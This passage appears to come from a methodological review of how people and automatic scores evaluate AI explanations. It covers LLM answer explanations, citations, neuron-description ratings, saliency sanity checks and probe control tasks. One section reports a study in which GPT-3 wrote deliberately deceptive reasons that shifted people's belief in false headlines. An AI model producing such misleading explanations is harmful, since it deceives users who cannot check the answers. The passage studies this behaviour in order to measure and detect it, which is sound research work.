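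Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people spot wrong answers that they can't check themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. For each problem, participants saw an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and judged whether it was correct, earning 25 cents for each right judgment. Half the answers were wrong.

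There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer, the second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, and the fifth saw a two-sided explanation with reasons for and against. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of explanation afterwards, using only the problem and the answer. Everyone who saw reasoning also said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

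| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points | Reasoning called helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |

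People shown a reasoning trace accepted almost 15 points more of the right answers than people shown no explanation, and no more of the wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people shown two-sided explanations. These results don't fit the abstract, which says that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. The results for one-sided explanations fit a little better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4 points, but acceptance of right answers rose by almost 14.

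Palod and colleagues also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write in the introduction that traces and explanations written afterwards significantly increased false trust, but in their results it was highest in the group given no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 41% and 44% in the other groups.

The study is too small to settle the matter. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments. Even if the judgments were all independent, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of traces over no explanation (21.0 minus 6.2 points) would run from about −4 to 34. Two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, with an interval from about −7 to 21. The results include no significance tests. A 2025 study led by Sunnie Kim, which used general knowledge questions, may better support the abstract's claim. According to Palod and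 colleagues' summary, explanations in that study made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

People rated 83% of V3's one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answer, even though V3 never saw R1's working and could have described it only by coincidence. They rated only 56.5% of the traces as helpful for this, although the traces were the text R1 wrote on its way to the answer. The 83% is close to a false approval rate, but not quite one, because the two models may have solved some problems in the same way.

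The reported figures also imply that people called one-sided explanations helpful for about 84% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones. For traces, the shares were about 62% and 51%. Ratings of one-sided explanations were therefore almost unrelated to whether the answer was right, and ratings of traces were weakly related to it. The difference for traces may not be due to the traces themselves, because people judged the answer first and may have marked down a trace because they had just rejected the answer.

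### Reasons that support a wrong output

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested reasons written to mislead, which the exam study did not include. In the experiment, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict and could change their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

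A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. This is good evidence that the reasons themselves had an effect, since both groups saw wrong verdicts and only one saw reasons for them. It doesn't show how much of that effect came from the content of the reasons, because no group saw a placebic reason such as "This is true because the evidence supports it".

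Some of the effect probably came from the content of the reasons. The researchers had sorted the reasons by logical validity, meaning whether the verdict would follow if the reason were true. People believed false headlines significantly less when the deceptive reason was invalid (p = 0.02). Validity made no significant difference for true headlines.

The paper's title refers to another result, that deceptive reasons changed beliefs more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they suggest that the deceptive reasons may have been more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest reasons had less room to change ratings. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only one point after an honest reason but down by three after a deceptive one. If most people's initial ratings leaned toward the correct answer, deceptive reasons would change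 them more even if both kinds were equally convincing.

People who are checking for false explanations can also miss them. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers checked the truth of the explanations themselves, following the procedures of professional fact-checkers. Yet its printed example of an honest explanation supports the incorrect statement that the black box in a plane is black, while its example of a deceptive explanation correctly states that the box is bright orange. Both examples come from a set of trivia questions that the published results leave out.

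Explanations can also make an inaccurate output more persuasive. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants and an AI system's score for each. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw explanations of the scores. Everyone then scored the applicants themselves, and the researchers measured how far these scores were from the system's.

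Explanations made little difference when the system was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, people with explanations stayed closer to the wrong score than people without them. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that explanations would instead help people notice when the score didn't match the CV. The result is more worrying than a similar one from the exam study would have been, because these participants could see the evidence. They used it to some extent, since they trusted the system less when its scores were wrong.

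### Citations and explanations that people barely look at

A citation takes less work to produce than a written reason, and a reader can check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw the top results of a web search for the answer's text. Others saw random citations taken from earlier participants' questions, which makes them shuffled explanations. Neither kind showed where the model had got its answer, because the search took place after the model had written it.

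Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimate that a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points and that using a random citation instead reduced that gain by 0.27 points. A random citation would still raise trust by about 0.13 points.

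According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but the increase for random citations, 0.13, is too small to support this. Its standard error would be about 0.1 even if all the ratings were independent, so chance could easily produce an increase of that size. The ratings were not independent, because each person gave ten. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.3, the standard errors nearly double, and the difference between relevant and random citations is no longer significant.

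Another reason to doubt that difference is that people rarely saw where the citations led. Each citation appeared as a number, and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%, so for the other 90%, relevant and random citations looked the same. To lower average trust by 0.27, seeing an irrelevant address would have had to lower trust in an answer by almost three points each time. But answers whose random citations people had checked still averaged 7.55. People could also have become less trusting of later answers, but the researchers looked for this and found no significant drop. Much of the difference may therefore be a chance difference between the people in the two groups.

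If so, the experiment mainly compared answers with and without a citation number, and the number alone raised trust by about 0.4 points. People may reasonably trust a claim more when its source can be checked, but that reasoning fails if the citations are random and hardly anyone checks them.

Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked random citations trusted the answers no more than people who saw no citations (7.55 against 7.73, p = 0.38). But people checked more often when they trusted an answer less, so this result compares a sceptical minority with everyone who saw no citations. It does not establish that checking protects people from being swayed by random citations. A fairer test would compare checked random citations with checked relevant ones, ideally after telling a random half of the participants to check.

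Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people to judge the same pair of answers twice, first without explanations and then with them. Showing the supporting passages raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored the passages when the question was subjective.

People often spend little time on explanations of other kinds too. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first prediction, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final prediction. Some groups saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation of which facts about the student had mattered most, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five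 seconds on the step that showed the AI's suggestion.

The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to pick the wrong option, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed it. This figure overstates how often people skip explanations, because the case was the easiest in the set and the system always agreed with the participant's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. People took about 46% less time when the system agreed with them. They also spent about four times as long on a suggestion with a text explanation as on one with no explanation.

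Accuracy among the 283 people in the analysis rose from 65.5% before the suggestion to 72.3% after it. Spillner and colleagues infer that people got useful information from the suggestions and explanations. But the system was right 73% of the time, so people could have reached 72.3% by following its suggestions without reading any explanation, and a quarter of them were not shown one.

Hurried raters may judge an explanation only by its form, so researchers could record reading times and compare the false approval rates of fast and slow raters.

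### One explanation alone or several together

The clearest evidence that raters can recognize an uninformative written reason comes from an experiment that showed good and bad reasons side by side. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, collected more than 2,000 reasons from people who explained their moves aloud while playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They trained a small neural network on these reasons to write new ones for new moves. Then 128 other people watched five moves, each with three reasons. One came from the network, one was the human reason that three researchers judged best for the move, and one was a human reason picked at random from the collection.

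People rated the random reasons lowest on all four statements, including "This rationale adequately justifies the action taken". A random reason was usually a real reason for some other move, so it served as a shuffled explanation. People clearly noticed the mismatch, which was often obvious. One participant complained of a reason that mentioned an object that wasn't there.

The ratings do not measure faithfulness. Human players made the moves in the videos, and the network had learned to write what a person might say, so even its best-rated reasons did not describe how an AI system had chosen a move.

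In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) directly compared the two ways of judging. They asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters and to judge headlines suggested by GPT-3.5. The suggestions came in 11 styles. In some, the model explained its choice before or after the headline. In two others, the researchers told it to give a deliberately false explanation. One style had only a placebo opening before the headline, "After thinking deeply and considering a wide range of possibilities".

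Participants first rated the suggestions one at a time, and the average rating was close to 4 out of 5. The styles did not differ significantly in whether they made sense (p = 0.86), were useful (p = 0.92) or made people trust the assistant (p = 0.60). The same participants then ranked groups of suggestions by trustworthiness, and most pairs of styles differed significantly. False explanations ranked below genuine ones but above the placebic opening.

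Sharma and colleagues conclude that people who see responses in isolation trust them all about equally, even deceptive ones. The ratings suggest this, but the researchers ran no equivalence test, so there may be small differences. They acknowledge that the supposedly genuine explanations may not reflect how the model chose its headline. People may have ranked the false explanations lower because they were less relevant, without detecting that they were false. In their comments, several people gave irrelevant information as a reason for distrust.

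The ratings and the rankings differ partly because rounding hides small preferences. Someone who would privately put one suggestion at 4.1 and another at 3.9 would rate both 4 on a five-point scale, but would rank the first higher. If 75 of 99 people prefer the first suggestion, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is less than one in a million, even if all 75 think it is only slightly better. A tiny p-value from a ranking therefore shows that a preference is consistent, but doesn't measure how large it is.

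Showing reasons side by side can also change their ratings. In the Frogger experiment, half of the participants saw reasons from a version of the network given the whole screen, and half saw reasons from a version given only the area around the frog. The whole-screen version's reasons got higher ratings. Both groups saw the same best human reasons, but the group that saw them beside the whole-screen version's reasons rated them lower. Ehsan and colleagues think participants rated the three reasons relative to each other. A method's average score from one such study can't be compared with its score from another, because the score depends on which other reasons participants saw.

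| Format | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, each with one kind of explanation | How often people approve an uninformative explanation when they have nothing better to compare it with | Whether they would notice the difference if they saw both kinds |
| The same people rate several kinds in turn | Whether people's approval depends on the kind of explanation | How they would have rated each kind if they had not seen the others |
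| Several kinds side by side | Whether people can tell the kinds apart, and which they prefer | How often they would approve the worse kind on its own, and whether the better kind is any good |

Using separate groups to rate each kind of explanation comes closest to ordinary use, since a doctor or a chatbot user usually sees one explanation at a time. This design also needs more participants, because some people rate more generously than others, which adds noise to the comparison. Suppose ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8 from differences in generosity and 0.5 from everything else. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points, researchers would need about 350 people in each of two groups. If each person rated both kinds of explanation, generosity would cancel out and about 100 people would be enough.

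The cheaper design, which shows raters a real explanation beside a shuffled one, can lower the false approval rate because raters can see from the real one what a fitting explanation looks like. If they can't tell the two apart side by side, they are unlikely to tell which kind they are seeing when shown only one.

The two-sided explanations in the exam study are meant to give people something to compare in ordinary use, but the quality of the objections may limit how much this helps. In the paper's example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes a solver could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. V3 did not point to any such mistake in the answer. Much the same list could be attached to any integral, right or wrong, so a fair test of two-sided explanations would include a group that sees objections written for a different answer.

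## Human ratings of what neurons and features represent

A description of a unit (a neuron or an SAE feature) is a claim about every input, whereas a written reason concerns only one answer. If a unit in an image model "responds to dogs", it should be active on pictures of dogs and inactive on pictures of anything else. Raters usually judge such a claim after seeing about ten pictures, all of which strongly activate the unit.

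### Ten images and a five-point scale

In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) used this procedure to evaluate their own method of describing neurons. They ran a large collection of images through two image classifiers and recorded how strongly each image activated each neuron. Their method then labeled each neuron with whichever of the 20,000 most common English words best fitted its most activating images. It measured fit with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Three raters recruited online saw the word and the neuron's ten most activating images, and rated their agreement with the description from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5.

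The descriptions averaged 3.57. For ten neurons in each layer, Oikarinen and Weng also tested a word picked at random from the list, and these random words averaged 2.61. The lowest possible rating was 1, so the random words scored 1.61 points above the minimum, compared with 2.57 for the descriptions.

Oikarinen and Weng say the random words scored higher than they would expect and attribute this to noise. But random clicking can't be the whole reason. If some ratings were random clicks, averaging 3, and all the others gave random words a 1, about 80% of the ratings would have to be random clicks to produce an average of 2.61. The other 20% would then have to average 5.9 for the real descriptions, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 5. So either attentive raters often gave random words more than a 1, or careless raters tended to agree. Either would count as rater generosity, unless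 the random words often happened to fit.

Raters could still tell the neurons' descriptions from random words. The gap in average rating was 0.96, and the baseline covered about 100 neurons, so its standard error could not have been much above 0.2 even if ratings varied as widely as the scale allows. But many common English words don't name anything visible, which makes a random word easy to reject. Another neuron's description, such as "stripes" or "snorkeling", would have been a stricter baseline.

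The ten images were also among the 100 that the method used to choose the word. A good rating therefore shows that the word fits those images, but not that it predicts how the neuron responds to others.

Researchers don't need raters to check explanations of neurons in a classifier's last layer, because each of these neurons stands for a known class. Oikarinen and Weng's method chose the exact class name for 58% of the 267 output neurons whose name was among the candidate words. That figure is much easier to interpret than a rating of 3.57, but neurons in earlier layers have no known correct labels to check against.

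### What the top images leave out

Ten images are less than 0.02% of the collection that Oikarinen and Weng used. For some of the most interpretable neurons, they also looked at images that produced weaker activations. The descriptions still tended to match images from the top 0.1%, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed different things, only slightly related to the description. Some of this is unavoidable, because the collection has a limited number of zebra images, and the next most activating images for a neuron that responds to zebras have to show something else. Descriptions of colours matched the lower-ranked images better, presumably because the collection has many images of, for example, red things.

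Raters also never see images that fit the description but leave the unit inactive. Suppose a collection has 10,000 images, of which 3,000 show animals, 1,000 show dogs and 200 show terriers. A unit is active on all the terriers and nothing else. It is slightly more active on the 20 Yorkshire terriers, so the ten images that activate it most all show Yorkshire terriers.

| Description | Top ten images that fit it | Active images that fit it | Fitting images that activate the unit | Correlation with activity |
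|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire terriers | 10 of 10 | 10% | 100% | 0.31 |
| Terriers | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Dogs | 10 of 10 | 100% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Animals | 10 of 10 | 100% | 7% | 0.22 |

(The correlations treat the unit as simply on or off.)

A rater who gives "dogs" a 5 has answered the question correctly, since all ten images show dogs. The same goes for the other three descriptions. More careful or sceptical raters would not solve this problem, because raters don't see the 800 images of dogs that aren't terriers, which would reveal that "dogs" is too broad.

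Automatic scores can have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) made massive changes to the labels that record which inputs fit a description, and many common measures of description quality still gave the same score. In the terrier example, changing the description from "dogs" to "animals" triples the number of images that fit, but the top-ten score stays at 10 out of 10.

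One remedy is to generate the missing images. *COSY* (2024) turns a description into synthetic pictures and compares the unit's activity on them with its activity on a control set. Pictures of assorted dogs would show that the terrier unit doesn't respond to most of them.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, instead had people rate descriptions against samples from a chosen activation range, which can include weaker activations. They also asked whether each description was at the right level of detail, which might lead raters to reject "dogs" as too broad for a unit that responds only to terriers. However, a rater who sees only terriers can't know whether the unit would also respond to a poodle.

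### Rating the images instead of the description

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed the raters' task to selecting which of 15 images show what a description describes. The researchers, rather than the raters, then assess whether the description suits a neuron by correlating the raters' selections with the neuron's activity across its whole range.

A rater who approves of everything raises a method's score under the usual procedure, but here a rater who selects every image pulls the correlation towards zero. Selecting every image provides no information about which ones activate the neuron.

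Having three raters label each of the 50,000 images in a standard test collection for a single description would cost about $600. A random sample is cheaper but usually misses rare things. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a zebra, a sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. An image is informative if its activation is far from the average and the description's presence or absence in it is also far from the average. Nobody knows in advance which images fit the description, so SigLIP, an inexpensive model that matches images with text, makes a guess. The chance of picking an image is

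*q* = 0.8*s* + 0.2*p*,

where *s* is the chance based on SigLIP's guess and *p* is the equal chance that every image would have in a random sample. Each picked image then gets a weight of *p*/*q*. An image that was 20 times as likely to be picked as in a random sample counts one-twentieth as much, so the estimate isn't biased towards the images that SigLIP favoured. The 0.2*p* guarantees that every image can be picked, and that none gets a weight above 5.

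The other difficulty is that raters make mistakes. The researchers estimate that online raters were wrong about 23% of the time. At that rate on every image, a single rater's answers would correlate at only 0.18 with the terrier unit's activity, even for the perfect description "terriers". Terriers appear in 2% of the images, so wrong selections among the other 98% would outnumber right ones by about 15 to 1. Part of the problem is the choice of raters. On the researchers' test neurons, agreement between raters was 0.40 for the online workers and 0.77 for three of the researchers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

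To reduce the effect of rater errors, the researchers combine several ratings with Bayes's rule. They start with a probability that the image fits the description, for example 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. With an error rate of 23%, each rater who selects the image multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each rater who doesn't divides them by the same number. If all three raters select the image, the probability rises to 66%. If two of the three do, it rises to 15%, whereas a majority vote would treat the image as a definite match.

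According to Oikarinen and colleagues, importance sampling cuts the number of images needed about 13-fold, and the Bayesian method cuts the number of ratings per image about threefold. Together they make evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The savings evidently depend a good deal on the test. In a 2025 version of the paper, Oikarinen and colleagues had estimated factors of 30 and 5, from a test on five neurons instead of ten and with a rater error rate of 13%.

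### Which descriptions did best

The main study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. It used 180 images per description and three raters per image, and cost $2,160. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts but was limited to one concept in this study. INVERT picks the class label that best separates active from inactive images. Describe-and-Dissect has language models write the description. MAIA is a language model agent that can edit images and test how the neuron reacts.

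The researchers combined the ratings in two ways. One used the same starting probability for every image, so the result reflects the ratings alone. The other started from SigLIP's guess.

| Method | ResNet-50, ratings alone | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B-16, ratings alone | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
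| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers think this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activity. The two methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because their descriptions of the top images were too specific, as in the "Yorkshire terriers" mistake.

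The size of Linear Explanations' lead depends on whether the scores include SigLIP's guesses. The version in the study had learned its descriptions from SigLIP's labels, and SigLIP also supplied the starting guesses for the combined scores. On ViT-B-16, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was 0.088 with SigLIP's guesses but 0.008 with the ratings alone. With the ratings alone, the lead was not statistically significant on either classifier (p = 0.06 and 0.43). The guesses also reduce noise, so the larger lead could be real, but we can't tell from a comparison that uses the same model to write the descriptions and to help grade them. I would trust the comparison more if the starting guesses came from an unrelated model.

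Even the best averages are low. A correlation of 0.2 is about what the description "animals" would score for the terrier unit. This is partly because the ratings are noisy and partly because no short description could fit some neurons, such as one in ResNet-50 that responded to both trains and invertebrates. Descriptions of a few neurons in ViT-B-16 did much better, with correlations above 0.5, including one for a neuron that seemed to respond only to mountain goats. The usual procedure would probably have made the descriptions look far better, because it tests them only where they are most likely to fit.

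### Predicting which image activates a unit

Researchers can also test whether people can work out what a unit responds to without a description. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, and asked which of two new images activated the unit more. This is a form of forward simulation in which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

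The experiment covered 767 units from nine image models and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks, and about 10,600 failed only because the person had taken part before. The remaining responses, about 35% of the total, failed for other reasons, such as wrong answers to obvious questions or implausibly fast answers. A rating study that recruits people in the same way without these checks may include many such responses.

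People chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models, and newer and larger models were no easier to understand than older ones. If people either knew the answer or guessed with a 50% chance of being right, they knew it in about 60% of cases.

That result came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in the whole collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it for two models with slightly less extreme images, taking the strongly activating one from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit.

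The harder version could be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its peak and to something unrelated below it, since the examples would then illustrate the wrong thing. The researchers checked and found that activity tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This doesn't fully rule out the problem, because a smooth curve can contain a mixture of responses. Either way, people who had seen only the extremes could predict little about the rest of the unit's behaviour.

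### When the category gives the answer away

People can also pass this test without noticing what the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to fish scales. The nine strongly activating images all show fish, the nine weakly activating ones show dogs, and the choice is between a fish and a dog. Anyone can pick the fish without noticing the scales. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, call this a semantic confound.

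Three experiments with 481 people and 16,835 responses compared neurons with directions found by dictionary learning. A direction is a particular mixture of neurons, and dictionary learning is a search for mixtures that each correspond to one pattern. The experiments used non-negative matrix factorization for this rather than SAEs, which are another dictionary learning method. Each participant saw either neurons or learned directions.

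The first experiment used the existing test, and the second added a control for the confound. The researchers looked up the categories of the strongly activating images and searched the 400 least activating images for nine from the same categories. If they couldn't find enough, they moved to a broader category, such as from "terrier" to "dog", up to four times. In the fish example, both sets of images would show fish, and people would have to notice how the sets differed. The third experiment repeated the controlled test on another classifier, VGG16.

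| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no control | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50, with control | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| VGG16, with control | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |

If people had relied heavily on categories and the control had prevented this, both scores for ResNet-50 should have fallen. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points with neurons but rose by 1.6 with learned directions. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points and the two experiments had different participants, so the rise could easily be due to chance, and the fall is only slightly too large for that.

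The confound may have mattered little, or the control may not have removed it. Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and report that the control seemed only partly successful. A category four levels broader may contain very different animals, in which case people could still use the category as a shortcut. A more direct test would replace the nine strongly activating images with random images from the same categories. If people still chose correctly about 80% of the time, they would have been using the category in the original experiment too.

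The advantage of learned directions is the best-supported result here because it appeared in all three experiments. People did better with ResNet-50 than with VGG16 when they saw learned directions, but not when they saw neurons, so comparisons between models can depend on which of the two people see.

The directions may have benefited from how they were selected, though. For each neuron, the researchers learned ten directions from its 300 most activating images and kept the one that was most often the strongest on those images, but they made no similar selection for the neuron itself.

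These studies offer less evidence from people about SAE features themselves. Colin and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which one author rated 162 features and neurons from a language model and found the features substantially more interpretable. That author saw examples from across each unit's range of activity, which avoids the top-ten problem, but one team member's ratings can't show how other people would judge the same units.

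Random directions would be a useful baseline for all of these comparisons. Researchers could mix a layer's neurons in random proportions, collect the images or passages that score highest on each mixture, and have people rate or predict them without knowing which units were random. Even a random mixture's top examples may have something in common, especially if the collection has many pictures of the same few kinds of thing. If people scored 75% on random directions, then 76% on neurons would be only one point above the baseline, and 85% on learned directions would be ten points above it rather than 35 points above chance.

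## Controls that randomize the model or the labels

Random mixtures of a trained model's neurons still carry some of what the model has learned. Randomizing the model is a stricter control because it removes what the model learned. If clinicians like heatmaps from a randomized copy of a hospital's model as much as heatmaps from the real one, their approval can't be evidence about what the model learned.

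Researchers use several versions of this control, which leave different things intact.

| Control | What researchers randomize | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized weights | The weights of the model under study | The input, the model's architecture and the explanation method |
| Model trained on shuffled labels | The labels from which the model learns | The same things, plus whatever the model memorizes |
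| Probe trained on shuffled labels | The labels from which a small added classifier (a probe) learns | The trained model, and the probe's ability to memorize |
| Partly random SAE | Some of the SAE's weights | The trained model and the rest of the SAE |

### Heatmaps from models that have learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) randomized the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and recalculated the heatmaps at each step. Heatmaps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that drops negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when no learned weights remained.

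Integrated gradients gives each pixel a score, and its map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomized many layers. But when they included each score's sign, which shows whether the pixel counts for or against the output, the correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. The classifiers memorized these labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but were no more accurate than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers give the example of CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses. An explanation that stays the same after the diagnoses are reassigned does not explain how the scans relate to them.

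Such heatmaps can look sensible because they trace shapes in the picture. An edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness without using a model, produced images very similar to those from guided backpropagation. Other methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero too, and the digit's shape appears even if the gradients are random.

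This work compared heatmaps by eye and with similarity measures, so it shows that people could mistake a randomized model's heatmap for a real explanation, but not how often they would. To measure that, researchers could have clinicians rate a mix of heatmaps from the trained model and a randomized copy, without telling them which model produced each one.

### Disputes over the heatmap test

The test's result depends partly on how researchers compare the two heatmaps. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison includes the signs of the attributions. But a clinician looking at a single-colour heatmap doesn't see the signs, so the comparison without them may be more relevant to ratings.

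Binder and colleagues also found that the test rewards noise. One popular measure of similarity, SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + *C*) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + *C*),

where σ<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance of the two heatmaps, σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are their variances, and *C* is a constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero and the factor is small, which counts as a good result. A method that produced pure noise would therefore seem highly sensitive to the model's weights. Guided backpropagation does badly on this test, yet it clearly outperformed both plain and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the regions that each heatmap marked as important and measured how much the model's output fell.

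Randomizing only the upper layers also leaves much of the model's behaviour in place. Suppose some activations in the layer below are at least five times as large as an equal number of others. By Binder and colleagues' formula, random weights above them would make the smaller activations contribute more in total at most about 6% of the time. An accurate heatmap should therefore keep some of its structure. This doesn't justify guided backpropagation's heatmaps, which stayed the same even when every layer was random. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether the weights affect the heatmap, but not as a way to rank methods that pass.

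Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture, so a random network's heatmap may highlight the digit, just as the correct heatmap does. They built tasks in which only one of two objects mattered, such as naming the espresso in a picture of an espresso next to a baboon. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so the method does respond to what a model has learned. In Binder and colleagues' summary, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) similarly found that the same method can do very differently on the test when the model and task change.

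These results support the method, but they don't help someone looking at an ordinary photograph of one object. If a trained network and a random one produce nearly the same heatmap for that photograph, a high rating is no evidence about training, whether the similarity comes from the method or the photograph.

### Probes that memorize their labels

Researchers train a probe to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. High accuracy suggests that the model represents the property, but the probe may simply have learned the task from its labelled examples.

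*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with ELMo, an early language model. It randomly assigns one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorize them. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

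| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes look equally good on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo.

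Hewitt and Liang also ran a randomized-model control, in which they kept ELMo's representations of single words but used untrained layers in place of the ones that add context from the surrounding words. The linear probe still reached 96.3%, less than a point below its accuracy on ELMo's two trained layers (97.2% and 96.6%). Training those layers mattered more for a harder task, identifying which other word each word depends on grammatically, where accuracy rose from 79.9% with untrained layers to 89.7% on ELMo's first trained layer.

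In part-of-speech tagging, probes on ELMo's second layer were barely more accurate than probes on untrained layers, but their selectivity, which is measured with the random-label control, was 31.4 compared with 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on untrained layers do well by recognizing individual words, while probes on the second layer have to rely more on what ELMo learned about context.

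Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal solution to a control task is to memorize each word's tag and guess the most common tag for new words. In real language, a word can have more than one tag, as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the model was random, so the control doesn't measure the probe alone. A trained model can make words easier to tell apart, which helps the probe memorize and lowers its selectivity. Control tasks remain in use despite these criticisms, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probes.

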